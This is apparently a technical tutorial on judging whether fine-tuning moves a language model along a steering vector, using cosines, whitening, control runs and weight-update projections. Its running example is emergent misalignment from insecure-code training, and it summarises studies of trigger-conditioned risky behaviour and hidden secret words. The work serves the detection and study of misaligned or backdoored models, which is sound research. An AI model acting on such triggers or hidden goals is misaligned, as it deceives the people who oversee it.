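For the running example, Drake and Eberstadt used one fixed probe set for their main results and a different one in a later analysis. The rank-32 LoRA model's cosine with the persona direction was 0.11 on the first and 0.14 on the second, while the fully fine-tuned model's was −0.10 and −0.08. Both cosines kept their signs but changed by 0.02 or 0.03, so a difference of that size between models is too small to interpret unless both were measured on the same probe set.

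An average pooled across token positions should leave out the opening tokens, which can be averaged separately. Wang and colleagues used only the last 20 tokens of each passage because the vectors their adapters added sometimes became very large on the earliest tokens. If one token in a hundred shifts by 1,000 units and the rest by 10, that token contributes about as much to the average as all the others together. Yet Minder and colleagues found that the first few positions were generally the most informative about the training data. They averaged each position separately, so an extreme shift at one position could not affect the averages for the others.

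### The cosine of a random direction

To judge whether a cosine is large, it helps to know what a shift in a random direction would give. Let $u$ be a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, with every direction equally likely. Rotate the coordinates so that $v$ lies along the first axis. The cosine between $u$ and $v$ is then just the first coordinate, $u_1$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate differs from the others on average, so

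$$\mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

Positive and negative values of $u_1$ are equally likely, so its mean is zero and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Qwen2.5-32B has a residual stream of width 5,120, so the cosine between a random direction and any given $v$ has a standard deviation of 0.014. About 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.027 and 0.027 with $v$. In the 7B model of the same family, whose width is 3,584, the standard deviation is 0.017.

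Checking every layer increases the chance of a false alarm. If the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B were independent, there would be a 5% chance that at least one of them had a cosine beyond ±0.047. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so the correct 5% threshold is somewhat lower.

The highest cosine in the running example is 0.17, for a LoRA model of rank 1. This is about 12 standard deviations from zero, so a random direction would essentially never produce it. But the cosine also determines how much of the shift lies along $v$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the shift is the squared projection onto $v$ plus the squared length of everything at right angles to $v$, so the share along $v$ is the cosine squared:

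$$\frac{p_\ell^2}{\lVert m_\ell \rVert^2} = c_\ell^2 = 0.17^2 \approx 0.03$$

Only 3% of the squared shift is along the persona direction. That is about 150 times the average share for a random direction, $1/5{,}120$, but it leaves 97% of the squared shift unexplained.

A cosine many standard deviations above zero can therefore still reflect a small effect. It can also come from a shift unrelated to the behaviour. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, so fine-tuning never moves a model in a uniformly random direction, and an unrelated shift can have a cosine well above 0.014. Exceeding $1/\sqrt{d}$ is only a minimum requirement for a result.

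### The rank ladder

Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosine between the mean activation shift and the persona direction in models fine-tuned on insecure code, using LoRA at increasing ranks and full fine-tuning. All the models started from the instruct checkpoint.

| Fine-tune | Cosine with persona direction | Standard deviations from zero | Share of squared shift | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
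| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 12 | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 8 | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 4 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −7 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Among the LoRA models, the cosine and the rate of misaligned answers both fall as rank rises, as expected if movement along the persona direction caused the misalignment. But with three ranks and one training run at each, the pattern could have other explanations. Part of each positive cosine may also arise because the persona direction was built from LoRA models trained on the same data.

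The cosine changes most between rank 64 and full fine-tuning, where it drops by 0.15 and becomes negative. Misalignment falls by only one percentage point over the same step. Misalignment was already close to zero at rank 64, so moving in the opposite direction to the steering vector could hardly reduce it further.

The negative sign is real, but the insecure code did not cause it. Models fully fine-tuned on insecure code had an average cosine of −0.073 over four training seeds (spread 0.022), and those fully fine-tuned on secure code had an average of −0.065 (spread 0.011). Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the negative sign to full fine-tuning in general. With rank-32 LoRA, however, the cosine is 0.11 after insecure code and 0.001 after secure code. So only the LoRA models provide evidence that training data moved the model along the persona direction.

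The secure-code models also help explain the rest of the shift. Drake and Eberstadt computed a second direction, the mean activation of the instruct checkpoint minus that of the pretrained one. All four models fine-tuned from the instruct checkpoint (LoRA and full, insecure and secure) moved backwards along it, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80. Movement back towards the pretrained model therefore accounts for more than half of the squared length of each shift, whether the code is secure or insecure. The rank-32 insecure-code model moved 59 units back towards the pretrained model and 9 along the persona direction.

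### Projection and cosine can rank models differently

At rank 1, the LoRA model moved +15.1 units along the persona direction. The fully fine-tuned model moved −16.1. Judged by projection alone, the two methods have nearly equal and opposite effects, with full fine-tuning slightly ahead. But the rank-1 model's total shift was about 88 units and the fully fine-tuned model's about 154:

$$\frac{15.1}{88} = 0.17, \qquad \frac{-16.1}{154} = -0.10$$

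The two shifts are about equally long along the persona direction, but full fine-tuning moved the model much further in other directions. Its shift perpendicular to the persona direction is about 153 units long, compared with about 87 for the other. Drake and Eberstadt prefer the cosine for this reason. They conclude that the sign reversal is robust but the two sides are not symmetrical.

The cosine and the projection suit different purposes. The cosine shows how specific the change was to $v$, but it falls whenever fine-tuning also does something else, such as teaching the model to write more code. The projection measures the size of the change along $v$, which affects layers that read that component, and changes at right angles to $v$ don't alter it.

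The two rank-32 LoRA models moved almost equally far along the persona direction but had different cosines. The one built on the pretrained checkpoint had a projection of 8.1 and a cosine of 0.15, and the one built on the instruct checkpoint had a projection of 8.8 and a cosine of 0.11. The cosines differ because the total shift was about 55 units for the pretrained model and 79 for the instruct model, so the higher cosine doesn't show that the pretrained model moved farther along the persona direction. The small difference in projection doesn't show that the instruct model moved farther either, since the averages over five seeds are in the opposite order.

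Projection also allows a comparison with steering. Dividing it by the length of $v$ gives the number of copies of $v$ that would have moved the base model equally far:

$$\alpha_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{p_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

If $v$ had length 20, a projection of 15.1 would be equivalent to adding $0.76v$. If the base model only showed the behaviour when the experimenter added at least $3v$ at that layer, movement along $v$ would be too small to explain the fine-tuned model's behaviour on its own, however many standard deviations the cosine was from zero. If adding $0.7v$ were enough, movement along $v$ could account for the whole effect, even with a cosine of 0.17. Reporting the projection, the total shift and the length of $v$ alongside the cosine lets readers make this comparison.

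### Whether single tokens agree with the mean

Very different changes can have the same mean. Suppose every token shifts by 10 units along $v$ and 72 units along an orthogonal direction $b$. The mean shift then has a cosine of 0.14 with $v$. Now suppose instead that one token in ten shifts by 100 units only along $v$, while the others shift by 80 units only along $b$. The mean shift is the same, so the cosine is still 0.14. In the first case, fine-tuning acts as a constant steering vector that is poorly aligned with $v$. In the second, it steers exactly along $v$, but only on some tokens. The published cosines in the running example describe mean shifts, so they are compatible with either pattern.

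Comparing single-token shifts with each other distinguishes the two cases. The experimenter computes the cosine between the shifts for every pair of $n$ tokens. In the first case, all pairs have a cosine of 1. In the second, tokens of the same kind have a cosine of 1 and tokens of different kinds have a cosine of 0. The average over many pairs in the second case would be 0.82, which could be mistaken for good agreement, so a histogram of the cosines is more informative.

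With thousands of tokens there are millions of pairs, but the average needs no pairwise calculation. If the experimenter rescales every shift to length 1 and takes the mean $\bar{u}$, the average pairwise cosine is

$$\rho = \frac{n\lVert \bar{u} \rVert^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

With 40 tokens, a mean of length 0.95 corresponds to $\rho = 0.90$, and a mean of length 0.35 corresponds to only $\rho = 0.10$. The agreement score that Braun computed for contrast pairs also works for token shifts.

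The 40 adapter outputs that Wang and colleagues compared in Gemma 3 12B passed this check, but only in absolute value. A cosine near 1 in absolute value means two vectors lie on the same line, though they may point in opposite directions. To act as a constant steering vector, the shifts would also need to point in the same direction and be about the same size.

Wang and colleagues tested whether one constant vector could replace the adapter. They averaged the direction of the adapter's output over 20 tokens, scaled the vector to the output's average projection onto that direction, and added it to the original model. On a task where the model had to learn a numerical function hidden behind a codename, this vector performed as well as the adapter in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well. The adapter's output was close to a constant vector, but the small differences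 between tokens had some effect.

A single rank-1 adapter on a matrix that writes into the residual stream passes this check automatically, because it can only add multiples of one vector. Agreement between its outputs is therefore no evidence about what the model learned in training. The rank-1 model in the running example, by contrast, has adapters on every linear layer. Two matrices in each layer write into the residual stream, so by the late layers the shift can combine around a hundred separate directions.

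Lower rank does not guarantee better agreement either. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, LoRA adapters trained on insecure code at a single layer had token shifts that agreed more at rank 32 than at rank 4. A rank-4 adapter can still shift different tokens at right angles to each other, so low rank doesn't force the shifts to agree. The rank-32 adapters also tended to produce more misalignment, and training may have pushed them further along one dominant direction.

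Those single-layer adapters also show that a consistent shift need not be what causes misalignment. At layer 51 the shifts were consistent, but neither the adapter nor steering with the average shift produced much misalignment. Average shifts from layers 21, 31 and 41 did make the original model misaligned, but only at 150, 35 and 20 times their natural size, respectively, and the steered models were less coherent than the fine-tuned ones. The shifts were measured on text unrelated to the misaligned answers. The adapters may shift activations much more on the questions that elicit misalignment, or the behaviour may depend on parts of the shift that averaging removed. Measuring the shift token by token on those questions would help distinguish these explanations.

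## Why a cosine can be high or low for the wrong reason

A fine-tune can shift activations towards a behaviour's steering vector even if it is unrelated to that behaviour, or produce the behaviour with a cosine near zero. Both errors have several possible causes, most of which are easy to check for.

### Directions along which activations vary most

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, a property called anisotropy. If a few directions account for most of the variance, two otherwise unrelated vectors can have a high cosine because both have large components along those directions.

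Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates with variances of 100 and 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. A move of 10 units along the first coordinate is one standard deviation, as is a move of 1 unit along the second. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so their whitened cosine is 0.

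Real activations also have correlated coordinates, so the general formula uses the inverse of their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\cos_w(a, b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma^{-1} b}}$$

The best data for estimating $\Sigma$ are the base model's activations on ordinary text, taken at the same layer and the same kind of token position as $v$. Fine-tuning then can't change the scale used to measure its effect.

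Drake and Eberstadt computed raw and whitened cosines for pairs of persona directions. The directions from models trained on risky financial advice and on extreme-sports advice had a raw cosine of 0.57, which looks like substantial overlap, but a whitened cosine of 0.04. For the insecure-code directions from the pretrained and instruct checkpoints, whitening reduced the cosine from about 0.80 to 0.31, so the overlap is real but much smaller than the raw cosine suggests. Both comparisons are between two steering vectors. The cosines between activation shifts and the persona direction, such as the 0.11 for the rank-32 LoRA model, are raw, and whitening could raise or lower them. In the two-coordinate example, whitening raises the cosine between the shift (10, 1) and the vector (0, 1) from 0.10 to 0.71.

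Anisotropy also changes the chance level. The value of $1/\sqrt{d}$ assumes that all directions are equally likely. If shifts instead follow the same covariance as the activations, the cosine between two unrelated vectors has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. With equal variances this is $1/\sqrt{d}$ again. Now suppose that 10 of 5,120 directions have a variance of 1,000 and the rest have a variance of 1. The standard deviation is then 0.21, about 15 times larger than 0.014, and a cosine of 0.17 would be unremarkable. Random vectors that ignore the covariance can't reveal this problem. A fine-tune on harmless data can, which is why the cosine of 0.001 for the secure-code LoRA model is better evidence than a comparison with random directions.

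Whitening has its own difficulties. An estimate of $\Sigma$ from fewer activations than there are coordinates has no inverse, and even with more data the smallest variances are unreliable. The usual solution is shrinkage, which mixes in a matrix with equal variances:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

The whitened cosine can depend strongly on the choice of $\lambda$. In the example of (10, 1) and (10, −1), it is 0 without shrinkage, 0.20 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.72 with $\lambda = 0.1$. When Drake and Eberstadt varied their shrinkage over the same range, the cosine stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 for the pretrained and instruct directions, and between 0.27 and 0.29 for the insecure-code and medical directions. Anyone who reports a whitened cosine should also report how much it changes with $\lambda$.

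Whitening also magnifies noise. If $v$ is a difference between two averages of $n$ examples each, its sampling noise has covariance $2\Sigma/n$. Whitening spreads this noise evenly over all $d$ directions, so its total squared length becomes $2d/n$, or about 102 for 5,120 coordinates and 100 examples per average. Suppose the true difference has a whitened length of 5. Two independent estimates of it would have a whitened cosine of about 25/(25 + 102), or 0.20. Shrinkage reduces the effect, but noise instead of anisotropy can still cause the cosine to fall after whitening. Whitening the two split-half vectors as well and using their cosine as the ceiling accounts for this. If Drake and Eberstadt calculated their split-half reliability of 0.98 after whitening, it rules out noise as the explanation for their drops.

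A high whitened cosine shows that two vectors agree after correcting for ordinary variation in the activations. Later layers may still not respond to either vector, even if activations rarely move along it. Steering with the vector tests whether they do.

### Movement that almost any fine-tuning causes

Fine-tuning on harmless data also moves a model, often in the same direction as fine-tuning on harmful data. In the running example, all four instruct models moved back towards the pretrained checkpoint, with cosines near −0.78. The models that started from the pretrained checkpoint moved less along that direction, with no consistent pattern.

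An experimenter could easily mistake movement against the instruct-minus-pretrained direction for misalignment, because a model learns much of its refusal and polite behaviour during instruction tuning. The insecure-code LoRA model moved strongly against this direction, but so did the secure-code models, and so did the fully fine-tuned models, which gave almost no misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt use this result to argue against the view that emergent misalignment is a return to the model's state before alignment training. Their training prompts were plain text without chat formatting, which may account for some of the shared movement, though they did not test this.

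The shared movement can also enter a cosine with another vector. If $A$ is the shared direction, scaled to length 1, and $m$ is the mean shift, then

$$\cos(m, v) = \cos(m, A)\cos(A, v) + \text{the contribution of everything at right angles to } A$$

With $\cos(m, A) = -0.78$, the first term alone would add 0.23 to the measured cosine of a steering vector whose cosine with $A$ is −0.3. That is more than any cosine on the rank ladder, and training on harmless data would produce it too. The persona direction avoids this problem because its mean absolute cosine with the shared direction $A$ over the late layers is only 0.04 in the instruct model and 0.06 in the pretrained one. The first term can therefore contribute only about 0.03 to the instruct models' cosines.

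The best remedy is a control model, trained from the same checkpoint with the same method and the same number of steps, on data that lack only the harmful part. Subtracting its mean shift removes whatever the two runs share:

$$m_{\text{specific}} = m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{control}}$$

The subtraction works only as well as the two datasets match. Secure and insecure completions of the same programming requests are closely matched. Ordinary chat data would be a poor control for insecure code, because the difference would include whatever the model learned about writing code in general.

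One control run may not be enough. In the first training seed, the cosine with the persona direction was 0.05 lower after full fine-tuning on insecure code than after full fine-tuning on secure code, but this gap almost disappeared in the four-seed averages. The LoRA result does hold across seeds, because the gap between insecure and secure code over five seeds was several times the spread between seeds.

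An experimenter who has no control model can instead remove the shared direction from the shift before computing the cosine. The rank-32 LoRA model moved about 79 units in total, with a component of 59 along the shared direction, so removing that component leaves $\sqrt{79^2 - 59^2}$, or about 53 units. The model's projection of 8.8 onto the persona direction hardly changes, because the two directions are almost at right angles, so the cosine rises from 0.11 to about 0.17. This is less thorough than a control run, since the instruct-minus-pretrained direction may not capture all the movement that harmless training causes.

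A control direction is also useful. If a fine-tune moves a model as far along a sentiment vector, for example, as along its steering vector, the movement is unlikely to be specific to the behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt found that training on bad medical advice moved a model much farther along a misalignment direction than along a direction unrelated to misalignment. Training on good medical advice had a much weaker effect.

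### The topic of the training data

Training on narrow data adds a second kind of shared movement, which depends on the data's subject. If every example is about finance, the model can lower its training loss by shifting its activations towards finance on all text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025) measured how much information about the training data this constant shift contains.

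Minder and colleagues studied 33 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had learned bad medical, financial or sports advice and become broadly misaligned. Another six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. For each model, the researchers translated the average shift on unrelated web text into the tokens it most resembled. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the model.

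An agent based on GPT-5 then received these tokens, along with answers to 20 ordinary prompts generated with and without steering along the average shift. The agent had to work out what the model had been fine-tuned to do, and could send a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. A second language model, which had the correct answer, graded each attempt from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

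| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation shifts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation shifts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that sent no prompts but had the activation shifts did far better than one that could send 50 prompts without them. It was less successful at detecting misbehaviour, reliably recognising misaligned training data or odd behaviour from the shifts alone in only three of the six misaligned models. This suggests that the subject is often easier to identify from the average shift than the misalignment is.

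A topic shift can produce a high cosine when the steering vector contains the same topic. Suppose an experimenter builds a misalignment vector by contrasting harmful financial advice with harmless answers on general subjects, and the vector has 8 units of misalignment and 6 of finance in perpendicular directions. A model trained on sound financial advice might shift purely along the finance direction. Its cosine with the misalignment vector would be 0.6, even though the model had not become misaligned. If both sides of the contrast were about finance, the finance component would cancel and the cosine would fall to zero.

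The first remedy is therefore to match the topic on both sides of the contrast. The second is to use a control model trained on harmless data about the same subject, such as good medical advice for a model trained on bad medical advice. Measuring at later token positions helps less, because Minder and colleagues still found some information about the training data there. Comparing the fine-tuned model with an earlier checkpoint doesn't hide the topic either. On five false-fact datasets, the agent did about as well when they used the pretrained model as the baseline instead of the chat model, even though the shift then included the effects of chat training.

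Researchers who train the models themselves can weaken the bias by mixing in unrelated text. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. One web sample for every ten documents already weakened the bias considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed almost all of the detectable bias but also made the model learn the false facts less well. This side effect was smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen even at the highest ratio. Training on fewer documents also reduced both the bias and how well the models learned the false facts. Removing the average shift from the fine-tuned model made it worse at predicting its training documents, so the bias had improved its fit to them.

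Format can cause the same error as topic. This might explain why, in the running example, full fine-tuning on secure code and on insecure code gave nearly the same negative cosine with the persona direction. These models often answer in code. If the aligned answers used to build the persona direction contained more code than the misaligned ones, the direction would point partly from code towards prose, and all of these models would appear to move against it. Drake and Eberstadt counted the usable misaligned answers for one seed among its coherent prose answers, which suggests that they built the directions from prose alone. If so, this explanation is less likely. The cosine between the persona direction and a code-minus-prose direction would show how much format matters.

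### Changes that occur on only some prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide a shift that happens on only a few of them. Suppose fine-tuning moves activations by 5 units along $v$ on 10% of prompts, and by 2 units along a format direction, at right angles to $v$, on all prompts. The mean shift is then 0.5 units along $v$ and 2 along the format direction, which gives a cosine of

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2^2}} = 0.24$$

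On the affected prompts alone, the cosine is $5/\sqrt{5^2 + 2^2}$, or 0.93. The size of the error depends on how common the affected prompts are in the probe set:

| Share of prompts affected | Mean projection onto $v$ | Cosine of the mean shift with $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 5 | 0.93 |

If the behaviour depends on a trigger that appears in only 1% of the probe prompts, the cosine is within the range for random directions in Qwen2.5-32B, even though the model moves strongly along $v$ whenever the trigger is present.

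An experimenter who knows which prompts produce the behaviour can average the shift over those prompts separately. The prompt template can matter as much as the question. The insecure-code LoRA model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time with the plain-text template it was trained on, but 2.1% of the time with its usual chat template. Measuring the shift with both templates would show whether movement along the persona direction also depends on the template.

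When the trigger is unknown, the experimenter can plot the projection of each prompt's shift onto $v$. In the example, most projections would be near 0 and one in ten would be near 5. Principal component analysis of the shifts, after subtracting their mean, can find the direction without using $v$. The format shift is the same on every prompt, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves only variation along $v$. The first principal component then has a cosine of 1 with $v$ in absolute value, whereas the mean shift has a cosine of 0.24. In a real model, other input-dependent changes would also affect the first component, so it makes sense to compare $v$ with the first several components.

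Conditional behaviour can also start with a shift that is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues found that adding a constant vector at the last token made a model take risky options only when a trigger was present. The model was right almost every time on new prompts like those in training. Attention may explain this. The model compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies information from the tokens whose keys match. The added vector may change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key, and the information copied from the trigger may then make the model more likely to choose the risky option. Consistent with this, the trigger stopped working when Wang and colleagues restored the last token's original queries in all layers.

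If this explanation is right, the activation shift at the layer where the vector is added is the same with and without the trigger, and it need not lie along a risk direction. Movement along that direction would appear only in later layers, on prompts with the trigger. Measuring the cosine at a single layer could therefore give a misleadingly low value. Plotting the projection at every layer, separately for prompts with and without the trigger, would show where the two diverge.

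### Different vectors that do the same work

Even on the right prompts, a fine-tune can have the same effect as $v$ while moving in a different direction. In an extreme case, the codename task of Wang and colleagues, trained vectors had low cosines with the obvious contrastive vector and with each other. A trained vector was no closer to the contrastive vector for its own function than to those for other functions, so the cosine couldn't be used to tell which function the vector had taught the model. A low cosine with $v$ may therefore depend more on the random seed than on the behaviour.

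Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, examined what steering vectors do inside the model. They obtained refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways, using the same layer within each model. The first vector was the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They trained the other two, one to make the model predict responses with the desired behaviour and the other to make it prefer those responses to alternatives. Cosines between vectors from different methods ranged from 0.10 to 0.42.

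For each vector, they looked for the circuit that carries its effect, meaning the set of connections between attention blocks, MLPs and the output that matter for the change in behaviour. To estimate the importance of a connection, they calculated how much the output would change if that connection alone carried its steered activation instead of its normal one. They then kept the most important connections, set all the others to their unsteered values, and measured how much of the steering effect remained:

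$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the steered next token to the unsteered one, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the whole model with steering, and $\emptyset$ is the model without steering. For the difference-of-averages vector, about a tenth of the connections was enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85.

Circuits for the three vectors shared roughly 90% or more of their connections, as a proportion of the smaller circuit. When Cheng and colleagues steered with one vector but let only another vector's circuit carry the effect, most of the effect remained. Random circuits twice as large had a faithfulness below 0.10. This is good evidence that the vectors work through the same parts of the model, though two vectors could still send different information through the same connections. The study also covers only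 one behaviour, in fairly small models.

Coordinates that contribute little to a vector's effect also help explain the low cosines, because they still count towards the cosine. Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of a refusal vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect, and the methods agreed on some of the important coordinates. Suppose two vectors of equal length have the same effective part and unrelated ineffective parts. Their cosine is then the effective part's share of the squared length. If the cosine is 0.25, the effective part has a quarter of each vector's squared length, or half its length, which could be enough to produce the whole effect.

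The remedy is to compare the vectors' effects. The experimenter adds the mean activation shift to the base model, then separately adds $v$ at a matched strength, and records the average change each causes in a later layer or in the output. The cosine between those two changes ignores differences between the vectors that have no effect there. For example, suppose $v = (1, 3, 0)$, the mean shift is $(1, 0, 3)$, and the model's later layers depend only on the first coordinate. The vectors have a cosine of 0.1, but they cause identical changes. The experimenter should also test a random vector of the same length, because almost any disturbance may cause some of the changes in later layers.

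Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than similar changes inside the model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, training one vector at one layer in each run. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 14.3% without steering and 43.8% after full fine-tuning. A vector at the last layer raised it to 29.4%, about half of that gain. But the vector mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any steering, produced about three quarters of the vector's improvement. Someone looking only at accuracy could mistake a vector that changes the opening word for one that changes how the model reasons.

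### Shifts that change direction between layers

Later layers transform a shift as they pass it on, so the same change can have a high cosine with $v$ at one layer and a low one a few layers later. Sinii and colleagues measured this transformation with their single-layer vectors. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors at most layers gave similar accuracy, between about 35% and 40%. One possible explanation was that a vector added at an early layer turns into the vector that training would have found at a later layer.

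To test it, they added the vector for one layer and recorded the resulting shift at each later layer. They then computed the average cosine between the shifts on individual tokens and two other vectors, the mean shift at that layer and the steering vector trained there. The results for the vector added at layer 5 of the model's 28 layers, numbered from 0, are typical:

| Layer where they measured the shift | Cosine with the mean shift | Cosine with the vector trained at that layer |
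|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 27 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

One layer later, the cosine with the trained vector was only 0.43. By layer 16 it was 0.12, although shifts on different tokens were still moderately similar to each other. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If an experimenter used a trained vector from layer 16 as $v$ and tested a fine-tune that acted like the layer-5 vector, they would find little movement along $v$, even though both vectors improve the same skill.

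Vectors added at different layers can look unrelated in the middle of a model but have similar effects by the end. Sinii and colleagues compared the average shifts that such vectors produced after Qwen's final layer. Every pair had a cosine of at least 0.75, except those that included the last-layer vector. Its cosine with the others was only about 0.21, which fits its separate role in choosing the opening word.

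A low cosine can also reflect a real difference in function. Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the original ones. Neither new vector matched the original's performance on the reasoning task, so training could not fully replace what the original direction did. Orthogonal vectors can still produce the same behaviour in other tasks, since earlier work that they cite found hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code.

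The simplest remedy is to extract $v$ again at every layer where the experimenter measures the shift. This works better for contrastive vectors than one might infer from the table. Sinii and colleagues trained each layer's vector in a separate run, but contrastive vectors for different layers come from the same texts and the same forward passes, so the later vectors already include any change the intervening layers make to the difference between the two groups of examples.

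If $v$ is available at only one layer $i$, the experimenter can let the base model carry it forward. This means adding $\alpha v_i$ at layer $i$ and averaging the change it causes at a later layer $\ell$:

$$\tilde{v}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[ h_\ell(x_j;\, \alpha v_i) - h_\ell(x_j) \right]$$

where $h_\ell(x_j;\, \alpha v_i)$ is the activation with the vector added. The cosine of the mean shift $m_\ell$ with $\tilde{v}_\ell$ then compares the fine-tune with what steering would have done at the same point in the model. The strength $\alpha$ matters because later layers are not linear. A sensible choice is the strength that moves the base model as far along $v_i$ at layer $i$ as fine-tuning did.

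A shift can also have a high cosine with $v$ in the residual stream and still have little effect on the next layer, because attention blocks and MLPs read a normalised copy of the stream, in which learned factors make some coordinates larger and others smaller. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21% accuracy, compared with 35% to 38% at the layers on either side. Sinii and colleagues traced the loss to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. Training a vector to act just after that step recovered most of the performance. Computing the cosine again on the normalised activations of both models shows how much of the match reaches the next layer.

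## Projecting the weight update onto the steering vector

Activation shifts depend on the text run through the two models, so an experimenter can easily miss a change that occurs only on rare inputs. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's requires no text, and the difference $\Delta W$ includes every change that training made. Measuring how much of it writes along $v$ then takes a few matrix products. $\Delta W$ determines how each matrix's output changes for any input, but it contains no information about which inputs the matrix will receive.

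### The share of an update along the vector

The token embedding starts the residual stream, and each layer's attention output matrix and MLP down-projection add to it. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, so 128 matrices besides the embedding write to the stream. The other large matrices read from it: the query, key and value matrices, the MLP's gate and up-projections, and the unembedding, which turns the final activation into token scores.

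On an input $z$, fine-tuning changes what a writing matrix adds to the stream by $\Delta W z$. If $v$ has length 1, the component of this change along $v$ is $v^\top \Delta W z$. The row vector $v^\top \Delta W$ therefore contains everything the update can do along $v$. Comparing its squared length with the sum of all squared entries of $\Delta W$ gives the share of the update that writes along $v$:

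$$s(v) = \frac{\lVert v^\top \Delta W \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2}$$

The shares of any $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the average share of a random $v$ is $1/d$, as it was for the squared cosine. For a stream of width 5,120, that is about 0.02%.

This average holds for every update, but the spread around it depends on the update's rank. If $\Delta W$ has rank one, $s(v)$ is the squared cosine between $v$ and the update's only output direction, and about 5% of random directions have a share more than 3.8 times the average. If $\Delta W$ is spread evenly over 32 directions, the standard deviation of $s(v)$ is a quarter of its average, and a random direction almost never reaches 3.8 times the average. It is therefore worth reporting where $s(v)$ falls among the shares of 1,000 random directions, as well as its ratio to their average.

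When combining many matrices, the experimenter should add up the numerators and the denominators separately before dividing. Otherwise a matrix that hardly changed counts as much as one that changed a lot. The experimenter should also use the $v$ from each matrix's own layer, since steering vectors change direction from layer to layer. Some models, such as Gemma 2, normalise the outputs of the attention block and the MLP before adding them to the residual stream, so the experimenter must first multiply the rows of $\Delta W$ by the normalisation's learned scaling factors.

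### LoRA adapters

A LoRA update is a product $BA$, and it is tempting to treat each column of $B$ as a steering vector and the matching row of $A$ as the condition that activates it. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) interprets adapters in this way. The sum of all the terms is well defined, but the single columns are not, because any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$ can mix them without changing the model:

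$$BA = (BM)(M^{-1}A)$$

Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $B$ has the columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose cosines with $v$ are 1 and 0. If $M$ is a rotation by 45 degrees, the new columns are $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and both cosines are 0.71 in absolute value. The two versions of the adapter give identical outputs on every input, but an experimenter who reports the cosine of the best-aligned column would report 1 for the first version and 0.71 for the second.

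The share $s(v)$ of the product doesn't change under this mixing. Computing it doesn't require the full matrix either, because

$$v^\top \Delta W = (v^\top B)A, \qquad \lVert BA \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(B^\top B\, A A^\top\right)$$

and the second formula needs only matrices of size $r \times r$. LoRA implementations usually multiply $BA$ by a fixed constant, which cancels in the share.

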